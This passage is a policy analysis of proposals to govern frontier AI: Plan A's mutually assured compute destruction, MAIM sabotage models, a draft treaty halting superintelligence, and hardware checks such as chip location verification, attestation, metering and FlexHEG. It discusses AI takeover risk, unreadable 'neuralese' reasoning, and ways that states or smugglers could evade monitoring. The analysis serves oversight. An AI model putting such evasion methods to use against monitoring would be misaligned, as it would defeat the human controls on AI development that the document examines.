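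China would strike more readily if it would rather lose to the Americans than to AI, or if destruction might lead to a new deal instead of another race. It might also be too far behind by then to have a 36% chance. But the calculation supports Davidson's view that the threat depends on both governments remaining convinced that a fast explosion is unacceptably dangerous. A new president might not share that conviction. Davidson also points out that Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to remove export controls on its chips. Owners of factories and robots would presumably lobby much harder against the destruction of nearly everything they had.

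Cold storage seems to involve a trade-off. It reassures Washington that America would not lose its original lead if the deal failed, but it also makes destroying computers less attractive to China, and so makes China's threat less believable.

As a smaller first step, Beijing could withhold the "continue" messages for a few days, investigate the alarm and then let the American chips restart. A leader might order such a pause much sooner than an air strike. But Washington would probably stop the Chinese chips in return, so even a pause would hurt China, and it would achieve nothing if the cheater had already disabled the switch.

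Davidson suggests a possible fix, which is to have highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres when they detect a violation, without waiting for people to decide. This would make the decision almost instant and the threat much more credible. It would also leave people no chance to question a false alarm. If the system had a 1% chance of triggering by mistake each year, the chance of it doing so within ten years would be nearly 10%.

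### Limiting the chips first

Davidson would prefer to start instead by banning new chips and chip factories and letting algorithms improve slowly. A cheater would then have much less hardware to use, and the breakout time would shrink more slowly.

Limited compute can make AI development less safe. Developers with plenty of compute can get more capability from large models that reason in readable text, but those with less may have to rely sooner on "neuralese", in which a model reasons in strings of numbers that people can't read. Davidson replies that someone will have to learn to align such models eventually. Better algorithms also leak to covert projects. He thinks developers could reduce the benefit to those projects by favouring methods that work only at large scale, or by designing software that runs very inefficiently on anything but the legal projects' hardware.

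He isn't sure which approach is safer, and suspects the AI Futures Project isn't sure either. His argument for limiting chips first is that a mistake would be easier to correct. If the two governments found they couldn't trust the new models, they could build more data centres, although this would take a while. But if they built the data centres first and then found they couldn't reliably destroy them, they would have to persuade people to give up some of the most valuable property in the world.

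The commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement who wanted to dismantle the chip industry expected that if the deal collapsed, rebuilding the industry and training leading AIs again would take 10 to 20 years. A response that took six days, or even six months, would then easily be fast enough. Someone defending Plan A answered that a slow intelligence explosion after the collapse isn't enough if the world has made little use of AI while the deal lasted. The deal is supposed to allow years of work by expert-level AIs, particularly on alignment, and those AIs need chips.

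Davidson raised this worry with the AI Futures Project before publication, in response to a draft. According to *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, the project answers it in a supplement and with mutually assured compute destruction itself, so the answer relies largely on the threat that Davidson doubts anyone would carry out. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the world adopts Plan A, but says every alternative is worse.

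In conversation with 80,000 Hours, he also described the problem as smaller than Davidson does, saying that a race after a failed deal would have one or perhaps two orders of magnitude more compute than otherwise. That matches Davidson's figure for 2033, but in the project's own supplement, compute grows by about four orders of magnitude by 2040.

### Sabotage without a treaty

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think rivals will threaten each other's computers whether or not they sign a treaty, a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. In their account, any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. DatacenterDynamics' *Former Google CEO suggests building data centers in remote locations* lists methods that include spying, cyberattacks and strikes on data centres or their supply chains. Blackmailed insiders could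 also tamper with models.

This approach needs no chip census, foreign auditors or agreement about Mongolia. But the targets are on the soil of a nuclear power that hasn't consented to an attack, so a strike is far more likely to start a war. The two countries also haven't agreed on when a strike is justified. Miles Brundage, in Kreps and colleagues, distinguishes a threat that enforces a defined safety standard from a pre-emptive attack, which arises partly because no such standard exists. Plan A should have the advantage here, but a smaller one if the rules kept changing in phone calls between presidents, because the accused country could say it had never accepted the rule it had allegedly broken.

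*Can the U.S. and China deny AI* tests MAIM by modeling how long attacks on compute would delay superintelligence. The model sets how much effective compute a given level of AI needs, forecasts when each country will have that much, then removes some of the chips and measures the delay. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as extra chips.

Destroying 50–90% of a country's present compute has little effect in the model, because the country adds more compute each year than the year before, which soon makes up most of the loss. Attacks on factories cause a peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if they come early. By the time a government has clear evidence of a dangerous AI, most of the chips needed to build it are already in place. Hitting both the data centres and the factories works for longer, and destroying each new data centre as it opens works better still.

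In the model, the victim can also seize 90% of its surviving compute and give it to its leading laboratory to use entirely for AI research. This response nearly cancels the effect of a single attack on the largest data centres and factories. After a weaker strike, such as a blockade of Taiwan, it could even leave the leading laboratory with more compute than it would have had otherwise.

The modelled attacks in the last year before superintelligence involve dozens of targets, but none delays it by more than three years. Such a campaign would be almost impossible for China, which would have more targets to hit and forces less able to reach them. China would also damage its own supply of imported and smuggled chips.

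Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Other critics of MAIM doubt that a state would risk massive retaliation, or that any event would be clear enough to prompt an attack. The model supports them in one respect, since leaders are less likely to risk retaliation for a delay of a few years. Plan A solves some of these problems by gathering the targets in known places and getting consent in advance. But the model also supports Davidson's point that destroying data centres achieves little unless the factories are destroyed too.

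### When one side is falling behind

Scholars of bargaining call the underlying difficulty a commitment problem. Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that two states may fight even though both prefer a peaceful settlement, if one is about to become much stronger and can't credibly promise not to use its new strength. The risk of war depends partly on how fast that change happens.

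Suppose the United States is pulling ahead of China, and the two countries are dividing something worth 100, of which 10 becomes available this year and 90 next year. If China fights now, it has a 45% chance of taking everything but loses 10 by fighting, so it can expect 35. If it waits, its chance falls to 15%. The United States can offer China all of this year's 10, but next year it has no reason to offer more than the 3.5 that China could then expect from a fight (15% of 90, minus 10). Waiting is worth 13.5 to China, so it fights. If its chance fell only to 40%, waiting would be worth 36, and China would not fight.

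Under Plan A, the United States gradually gives up most of its lead to prevent a sudden shift of power in its favor. Its share of the world's compute falls from 80% to 35%, and its discoveries become public. Davidson worries that China would then be well placed to win a race if the deal failed and nobody destroyed the computers. He thinks the plan reduces the risk of AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of China winning such a race, but he would like a version that kept the balance of power closer to today's.

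A stronger country's promise is believable only if someone or something enforces it. The blog Bayesian Investor quotes a hopeful suggestion that AI systems could eventually do so, but adds that they will be weak enforcers when Plan A first depends on them.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in Kreps and colleagues, explain why detection is likely to be difficult. AI's civilian and military uses are so closely mixed, and often so nearly identical, that checking them would expose a country's military and economic secrets. They call this an arms control "dead zone". They propose instead that a cartel of leading states and companies make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for instance with separate hardware or watermarks that others could check. Plan A's inference-only data centres use a similar idea, because a cheater would have to alter the machines before training on them. Inspectors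 might notice the alterations before the breakout began.

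## The draft treaty to halt superintelligence

Davidson's alternative to Plan A, which limits chips first, would still let AI advance slowly, whereas the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants progress towards superintelligence to stop everywhere, possibly for decades. In 2025 its researchers described four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. The researchers favoured one in which governments first build the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI worldwide (an "Off Switch") and then use them to halt frontier AI development. In the other three, the United States races ahead with a national project, governments regulate lightly, or rival states slow each other down through sabotage.

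Two treaty texts set out what a halt might require. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, accompanied the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. That November, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a revised version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The drafters say they are not policymakers and treat their numbers as best guesses.

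### What people could still train

Both texts divide training runs into three bands. Anyone may carry out a run below 10^22 FLOP without telling an inspector. A country has to report a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance and let the treaty's staff examine the code and data. Runs above 10^24 FLOP are illegal, though the treaty's agency may grant exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars.

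A lower limit of 10^23 FLOP covers further training of models that existed before the treaty. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP, and developers had released many of them for anyone to download. Governments cannot recall those copies, but they can try to stop people from making them much more capable.

The ceiling is deliberately below the 2025 frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues chose a level at which they did not expect models to be dangerous, given the algorithms of the time, and left some room for error. They would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

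### Finding every cluster above 16 chips

Any group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be at a declared site. Each country has 120 days to find these clusters, bring them under monitoring and submit a register of their locations and serial numbers, which it then updates every 90 days. Large data centres can stay where they are, under the same owners. Smaller clusters move into bigger buildings, and their owners use them remotely. A broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify that it has been destroyed, which would close the scrap loophole in Plan A's census.

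In an appendix, Scher and colleagues base the search schedule on how quickly a cluster could reach the ceiling. They estimate that 1,000 H100s would take about 12 days, 100 would take about four months and 16 would take two years. They therefore want monitoring to cover every cluster above 10,000 chips on the first day, above 1,000 by day 10, above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. Even the first-day deadline would be too late for a cluster of 100,000 chips, which could reach the ceiling in under three hours. The two-year deadline also conflicts with the 120 days in the treaty itself, so a country could be in breach for well over a year because its police had not yet found every cluster.

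Satellites can pick out sites with 10,000 chips or more. To find smaller clusters, governments would depend on sales records, interviews, informers and undercover work in the black market. The drafters expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find. Sixteen H100s and their cooling, for example, need about 22 kilowatts, roughly as much as three home car chargers.

At declared sites, inspectors could combine cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, devices on the chips, and operators' logs. They could check the logs by re-running some of the work. They could also require cables that are too slow for training but fast enough for running finished models. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

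### A ceiling that has to fall

The 16-chip limit is only useful if 16 chips take a very long time to train anything dangerous. The treaty defines an H100 as performing 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. At 40% utilisation, 16 of them perform

16 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10^15 operations a second.

They would reach 10^22 FLOP in 18 days and 10^24 FLOP in about five years. The drafters calculate two years for 10^24 FLOP because they assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chip's speed.

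Better algorithms shorten that time. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms become about six times as efficient every year. Scher and colleagues used an older estimate of three times a year. The table shows how long 16 chips would take to train a model as capable as one that needed 10^24 FLOP when the treaty was signed.

| Years after signing | FLOP needed (sixfold progress) | Time on 16 chips (sixfold) | Time on 16 chips (threefold) |
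|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 5 years | 5 years |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 10 months | 20 months |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 weeks | 7 months |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^21 | 8 days | 10 weeks |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10^20 | 34 hours | 3 weeks |

At the sixfold rate, the run drops below 10^22 FLOP after about two and a half years, and anyone could then do it legally and unobserved. To hold capabilities where they were, the treaty's agency would have to cut the FLOP limits to a sixth every year. The chip limit would have to fall just as fast, from 16 chips to fewer than three after one year and less than half a chip after two, when the agency would have to register gaming computers. Even at the threefold rate, the drafters reach a similar conclusion, writing that any "non-draconian verification regime" could survive only a few years of such progress.

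A cheater could also finish sooner by waiting. Someone who started training on the day of the signing and kept to that day's methods would need the full five years, while someone who waited 15 months and then trained with newer methods would finish less than two years after the signing.

The sixfold rate is probably too high for a world under a halt, since laboratories achieved it with huge numbers of chips, and some improvements work only at large scale. But a research ban would still have to hold algorithmic improvement to 26% a year or less to keep a model that needed 10^24 FLOP at signing above the unmonitored band for 20 years.

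The draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is already out of date. If algorithms became six times as efficient each year, they would be about 11 times as efficient in December 2026 as in August 2025. A training run at the ceiling would now be equivalent to more than three times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

### Banning the research

Both texts therefore restrict research into better training methods, better AI chips, and kinds of AI other than machine learning. The agency would decide which topics to ban and which to allow under supervision. A ban would also cover funding, teaching and publishing.

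Training spread across many distant sites is another restricted subject. If 100 flats each held 16 chips, and someone found a way to make all the chips work as one machine over ordinary internet connections, they could reach the ceiling in 18 days. This would be illegal, because the treaty counts chips that share a job as one cluster, but inspectors would have no large building to look for.

Governments would check the ban mostly by keeping track of people. American and Chinese officials could interview former AI researchers, follow where they live and work, and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. The leading conferences draw about 70,000 people, and millions have some basic knowledge of AI.

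Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would give inspectors a second source of evidence. The November draft allows these runs to use only techniques from an approved list, so an unfamiliar method in the code would suggest that someone had done banned research. Whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum abroad.

The drafters expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret effort. They concede that a project to develop a different kind of AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. They say they are "not excited about the prospect of restricting research", but see no other way to keep the limits on chips meaningful.

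Keeping track of people would also miss research done by AI. The treaty lets existing models keep running because, in August 2025, they did not seem able to help much with building a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues warn that if a model could automate a substantial part of AI development, inspectors would need more invasive checks to control how people used it as well as what they trained. By late 2026, AI was doing a growing share of the leading laboratories' research, so a treaty signed now would probably need those checks from the start.

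### Secrets and surveillance

These inspections would expose a lot of confidential material. The drafters' precautions include logging who sees the training data and forbidding inspectors to take storage devices out of the building. Military and intelligence sites could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors, although the drafters admit that other countries might think this unfair.

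Accidental discoveries could be more dangerous. A researcher who stumbled on a banned method would report it through a secure national channel to the treaty's agency. Under the November draft, the agency must pass everything relevant to compliance, unfiltered, to the United States and China, so both governments would learn of any shortcut to superintelligence. The proposal to station American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories has the same weakness. The book treaty has no such sharing rule, and its agency keeps the details of declared training runs to itself unless it finds a violation.

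The institute lists authoritarian lock-in as a catastrophic risk of AI, along with loss of control, misuse and war. Yet its treaty would have governments monitor the whereabouts of scientists who may have done nothing wrong. Scher and colleagues cite, as a possible template for severe penalties, a 1946 American law that allowed the execution of people who shared nuclear secrets with treasonous intent. They want to keep the restrictions narrow and acknowledge that overzealous officials could inconvenience the public for little or no benefit. But if the research ban failed, the treaty would have to intrude on far more homes and offices to remain effective.

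### Who can order an inspection

The two texts set the same FLOP limits and the same 16-chip threshold, which is twice the limit the book describes as clearly safe. They differ mainly in who makes the decisions.

| | Book treaty | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| Governing council | 15 countries, mostly by majority vote | United States and China at first, by consensus |
| Runs of 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approved if the agency raises no objection or delay within 30 days | American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve in writing |
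| Restricted AI research | Any improvement in the capability or efficiency of frontier methods | Significant advances towards superintelligence or dramatic savings in compute |
| Chip production | Monitored | Monitored, and the council may cap it |
| Inspection of a suspected site | Majority of the council | Consensus of the council |

The revision left an inconsistency in the November draft. Under the commentary, runs in the middle band need only be reported, but the treaty text requires approval from both countries' inspectors.

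The last row of the table, on challenge inspections, matters most for catching a hidden data centre. Under both texts, a government has 24 hours to open a suspected site. In the *If Anyone Builds It* version, a majority of the 15 council members can order an inspection over the host's objections. In the November draft, China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. Challenge inspections come from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it.

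Scher and colleagues defend the two-country council because, they say, it reflects who has power over AI. They expect both countries to rely on their own intelligence agencies anyway. That seems realistic, but an agency that finds a suspicious building still can't send anyone inside. Each country could also veto a formal finding that it had broken the treaty.

A clause on "Protective Actions" lets any member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence act without the council's permission, normally starting with sanctions and visa bans. If those fail or there is no time for them, the member may sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb data centres. It must publicly explain what it is attacking and when it will stop, and the other members promise in advance not to retaliate.

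A nuclear power whose data centres had just been bombed might not keep that promise. Plan A places the targets in Mongolia and Canada to reduce this danger. The drafters mention data centres in third countries and mutual kill switches as possible additions to the treaty but do not include them. A country that leaves the treaty must give 12 months' notice, surrender or disable its covered clusters and chip-making equipment, and accept that others may still attack it under the clause if it later tries to build superintelligence.

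### Checking a halt and checking a slowdown

Inspectors at a declared site would have an easier job under a halt than under Plan A. Plan A's inspectors have to distinguish permitted research from forbidden research, and the rules keep changing. Under a halt, a large data centre would mostly run models that existed before the treaty, so inspectors could work from a list of models that hardly changed. They could also insist on slow cables, or on switching the machines off, without interrupting any legal frontier training.

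Hidden chips matter more, though. Norvia's 10,000 undeclared chips, which needed about 290 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP, would reach this treaty's ceiling in three days. The treaty allows five days to answer a formal query, so Norvia would still have two left. One such run would put Norvia ahead of every country that had obeyed the treaty, but it would not be a catastrophe in itself, because the drafters set the ceiling below the level they considered dangerous.

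Under Plan A, a secret project has to compete with legal laboratories that keep advancing. In a comment on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, one of the scenario's authors estimates a roughly 10% chance that such a project would build AI that matches top human experts before 2040 without being detected. The rest of the world has AI that capable by the mid-2030s anyway. Under a halt, the legal laboratories stop advancing, so a secret project that made any progress would take the lead.

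However, it would have much less help. Nobody would be publishing new methods for it to copy, and there would be no legally developed expert-level models to steal. Which effect is larger depends on how much a small, isolated group could discover by itself.

*AI 2040* includes a halt as one of its shorter branches, called Plan S, for "Shut It All Down". According to *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, the AI Futures Project is sympathetic to the plan but doesn't recommend it, because it thinks the agreement would be unstable and hard to win support for. In the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement, the author who worried about 100,000 hidden chips described how those chips might undo a halt that dismantled the chip industry. In this scenario, talks about restarting AI safely have dragged on for years without agreement by 2040, while the secret project has made its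 algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient as they were in 2030 and is a few years from automating AI research.

That would be an improvement of 26% to 58% a year, enough to bring a 10^24 FLOP model into the unmonitored band within 10 to 20 years. It is unclear whether 100,000 chips could support such progress in isolation. The author's opponent replied that a clever AI in a basement would still need robots, factories and drones, and that in a world without advanced computing, other countries would notice it building them.

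The institute's draft is milder than that version of Plan S because it leaves the chips in place. Scher and colleagues accept that this makes breakout faster. Scrapping the chips and their factories would delay a cheater much longer, but people would lose the benefits of existing AI. The draft lets the council cap chip production, so the stock doesn't have to grow as it does under Plan A.

People also disagree about what a long halt would be for. The drafters would lift theirs once researchers had been solving alignment problems for years and experts agreed that the methods worked. One reader of *AI 2040* wanted to use the time to raise human intelligence, for example through genetics, so that smarter people could work on the problem. An author replied that changing whole populations this way would take at least 40 years, and that smarter people might just race faster. Another reader hoped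 that by 2126 the United States and China would be as friendly as France and Germany are today.

Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, doubts that Plan A would work as written, because people working with AI systems on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. But he thinks the attempt could turn up evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S. By 2033, Plan A would have multiplied the world's compute a hundredfold, and inspectors would have to find and monitor all of it. If the switch came a few years later, expert-level AIs would already be in wide use, and inspectors would have to check what people were asking the AIs to do.

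## Checks built into the chip: what works in 2026

The draft halt treaty, AI 2027 and AI 2040 all use hardware-enabled mechanisms to some extent. A few already exist. Nvidia's recent chips can prove their identity with a cryptographic signature, and Nvidia supplies software that checks roughly where they are. Others, such as a tamper-resistant meter of how much computation a chip has done, exist only as designs.

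In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 hardware-level mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term (needing engineering but no basic research), in need of research and development, or speculative. The mechanisms that a treaty between rivals needs most are the least mature. The ratings are one author's reading of public documents, so a chipmaker or an intelligence agency could secretly be further ahead.

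### Turning a delay into a distance

Suppose an American company sells a chip to a customer in Malaysia, and US officials want to check that nobody has moved it to China. A trusted computer in Singapore, known as a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key its manufacturer put inside it, then sends back the signed number. The signature identifies the chip, and the random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer. The landmark server measures how long the exchange takes.

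Light covers about 200 km of optical fibre in a millisecond. The signal has to travel both ways, so each millisecond of delay allows a distance of at most 100 km. If the reply arrives after 6 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 km of Singapore. It cannot be on the island of Hainan, in southern China, because Hainan is about 2,000 km away and a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. Even at 300 km per millisecond, the speed of light in empty space, it would take 13. Erich Grunewald, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, says officials "can rule out that the chip is further away".

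A slow reply reveals much less about where the chip is. With a delay of 30 milliseconds, which a congested network could easily cause, the chip could be up to 3,000 km away, a range that includes both Malaysia and a good part of southern China. Smugglers can slow a reply whenever they like, but this only enlarges the area where the chip could be. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that a chip that could be almost anywhere on Earth would look suspicious. With several landmark servers, officials can draw a circle around each one and look for the chip where the circles overlap.

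GPS would be far more precise than delay checks, but someone can fake a GPS signal with about $200 of equipment, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The paper gives delay checks an accuracy of roughly 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the method. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports such checks, puts the median error at about 60 miles. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the best case at about 20 miles. That distance corresponds to a timing error of a third of a millisecond, so even the time the chip spends computing its signature matters.

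Some methods locate chips more accurately by assuming that signals travel at the usual speed of internet traffic, which is well below the speed of light in fibre. IAPS warns that an adversary with a private fibre line could reply faster than expected and seem closer than it is. Relying only on the physical limit prevents this, but makes the circle of possible locations larger.

These accuracies suit export control, where the question is usually which country a chip is in, but a treaty inspector needs to know which building it is in. If Norvia built a secret site 15 miles from River, it could move chips there and the delay would not reliably change. Its rival would also need landmark servers inside Norvia. For example, Beijing is at least 950 km from Seoul, and a circle of that radius around Seoul also includes Shanghai.

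The check also doesn't show who is using a chip or what for. A company in Shanghai could rent the Malaysian chip over the internet without anyone moving it. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that chips in transit or in a warehouse are mostly out of reach too, because they are not yet connected. Norvia would keep its undeclared chips offline. The check is more useful when inspectors already have a register. If 10,000 registered chips stop replying, inspectors can ask about each one by serial number.

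CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, concludes that delay checks backed by physical inspections are the most feasible way to locate chips, but have "significant shortcomings" that have had too little attention. Jacob Feldgoise, one of its three authors, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that the team had simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and that inspections never caught more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks. Video inspections, chips sent in by post and inventory software all failed the team's security test. CSET wants a certified third party to run the landmark servers, since chipmakers and their customers both have a stake in the results. Under a treaty, both governments would have to accept that third party.

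### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

In the United States, delay checks have moved from research papers towards law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks on controlled chips, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. By July 2025, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would also have accepted periodic on-site audits, or certificates from American companies that kept control of their chips abroad, so an exporter could have complied without any mechanism in the chip.

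In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025) wrote that chip tracking was not yet viable and could do more harm than good. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said that Nvidia's engineers and officials had been much more positive in private. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

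On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its location software, Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software is free and already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre processors. Even if each were worth five H100s, that would be only about 2% of the 22 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2025. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes the software as combining server data with communication delays.

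Nvidia gave no start date and did not list the chips covered. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays a report that the signed statements work only on Nvidia's two newest families, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. That would exclude the H100, on which a small team has separately demonstrated delay checks.

Three days later the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, removing the last obstacle to its inclusion. The act would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The act was not yet law on 4 December, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had once seen no evidence of diversion,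 but at a hearing on the day of Scott's decision he acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

Location checks do not detect remote rental of chips. Separate Commerce Department rules, issued in November, address this by requiring a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

### Proving what software is running

The signature that identifies a chip can also be used to check its software. Nvidia permanently writes keys into each H100 at the factory. When the chip starts, it checks that Nvidia has signed its basic software, and it can then produce an attestation, a signed report on its software. Nvidia sells this feature to cloud customers as part of confidential computing, which fails to protect OpenBrain's model in the AI 2027 scenario.

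Under a treaty, a developer could use the same tools to prove that it had run an agreed safety test, or had left a forbidden dataset out of training, without showing inspectors the model. That goes beyond what the commercial product does. Ansari cites Lennart Heim, a compute policy researcher, and his colleagues, who judged that such detailed checks were not yet possible without looking directly at the customer's code or data.

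Scale is one obstacle. The implementations Ansari reviewed protected one processor at a time, but a frontier training run uses thousands. Nvidia announced in January 2026 that its Vera Rubin systems would extend the protection to a whole rack of 72 processors. Inspectors would still have to combine statements from hundreds of racks to describe one large run.

A matching fingerprint may also fail to show that a training run is legal. Norvia could use the same approved training program for a legal run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP and an illegal one of 2 × 10^26. The program's fingerprint would be the same for both, because the runs would differ only in how long they last and how many chips they use.

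### Counting the work

The chip needs a meter to catch that. An H100 already counts its arithmetic operations, memory use and traffic with other chips, but engineers added these counters to find faults, and an owner can reach them through the chip's basic software. The counters might be good enough for a domestic regulator dealing with cooperative companies, but a government that wanted to cheat could probably alter the readings.

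James Petrie, a hardware security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, has designed a sturdier meter. It spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each with an allowance that falls as the chip works. A block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari thinks the blocks would have to be larger, because protecting them against attackers who measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage takes extra space. Nobody has published a working prototype.

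Even perfect meters would not be enough if they reported only total operations. At the speed assumed earlier, River's 100,000 H100-equivalents perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations a year, roughly 13 times the limit for a single run. From that total alone, inspectors could not tell thirteen legal runs from one illegal one. They would also need to know which chips had been used to train the same model, and whether a new run had started from an old one. The meters would therefore need to keep signed records that inspectors could link across the whole data centre.

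### Licences that run out

Petrie's blocks can also switch a chip off. The chip produces a random number and sends it to the licence issuer, which signs it together with a new allowance. The chip then checks the signature against a key hardwired into its circuits. If no new licence arrives before the allowance reaches zero, each block disrupts the part of the chip it controls. AI 2040's "continue" messages would need something like this inside every chip.

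A gentler version, described by researchers at RAND, an American think tank, would slow the chip to 1% of its normal speed. It resembles Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to unlock features already in a processor. If all 200,000 of Norvia's declared chips were slowed this way, they would have the computing power of 2,000 chips at full speed. A run of 10^26 FLOP would then take about four years. But the chips could reach the halt treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in two weeks, so a 1% fallback would leave too much computing power for that treaty.

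If only the US government held the signing key, it could switch off China's computers during a trade dispute. Petrie and his colleagues suggest requiring signatures from every government in a group, or from most of them. If every signature is required, a single government can stop everyone's chips by not signing. Ansari rates this shared control as speculative, since nobody has built a prototype or settled what should happen when one government fails to answer.

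### Slower links between chips

Chips working on one model normally have to exchange results constantly, and an H100 can exchange about 900 gigabytes a second with its neighbours. One proposal would let chips communicate at full speed only within an approved group, called a pod, and limit links outside the pod to less than 1 gigabyte a second. An owner could still run finished models on each pod, but could not easily join many pods into one large training cluster.

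New training methods weaken this idea by letting distant machines exchange results much less often. The computers training INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers), synchronised only once every 38 minutes. At two bytes per parameter, a full copy of the model is 20 gigabytes. Sending one every 38 minutes needs an average of only 9 megabytes a second, under a hundredth of the proposed limit. A trillion-parameter model synchronising at the same interval would need just under 0.9 gigabytes a second, which a single restricted link could still carry.

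The calculation leaves out how well such a large model would learn. It is unclear whether training methods that use so little communication can keep up with the frontier, and even a limit that only made training less efficient would slow a cheater down. But no existing chip has this kind of restriction built in, and Ansari found no quantitative analysis of what speed would stop frontier training while allowing other scientific computing. Slower cables outside the chip are closer to practical.

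### A guard beside the chip

The most ambitious design, FlexHEG (Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee), combines metering, attestation and licensing in the sealed enclosure that AI 2027 borrows. A guarantee processor next to the AI chip monitors all instructions and data entering or leaving the chip, and signs a record. If someone breaks into the enclosure, it erases its keys and can blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the chip.

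In principle, such a record could show how much computing a run had used and identify its training data from fingerprints. It could also help show that none of the chips at Port had done any training last month, but to prove this, Port would have to account for all of its chips' time. The rules are software, so governments could change them without replacing the hardware. But each rule would have to be precise enough for a processor to apply, which would rule out AI 2040's looser ones.

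Petrie and his FlexHEG co-authors recommend open-source designs for the guarantee processor, so that rival governments could inspect every part of it. They are confident that some version is feasible, but say that early ones "may need to compromise on security", and that a high standard of physical protection could take several years. Nobody has yet manufactured a guarantee processor or tested one against physical attack. All the chip's traffic passes through it, and published work does not establish how much this would slow training. A single processor is easier to protect physically than thousands of scattered blocks, but an attacker who defeats it can bypass all the checks it enforces.

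### Why a state is a harder opponent than a smuggler

Ansari distinguishes three kinds of adversary. Commercial companies mostly look for flaws in software, and existing protections can deal with many of those. Well-funded groups outside government can also attack some chips physically, with equipment they can buy. States can examine and alter individual circuits in their laboratories.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | What exists in late 2026 | Opponent it suits |
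|---|---|---|---|
| Location by signal delay | Near-term in software | Nvidia's software, H100 demonstration | Most smugglers |
| Attestation | Near-term for commercial use, research needed against states | Sold in Nvidia chips | Companies and remote intruders |
| Metering | Research needed | Fault-finding counters | Cooperative owners, for now |
| Expiring licences | Research needed | Commercial feature-unlocking | Companies, if engineers build it |
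| Limits on links | Speculative on the chip | Nothing on the chip | Owners who depend on fast links |
| FlexHEG | Research needed | Designs | States eventually, if the enclosure holds |

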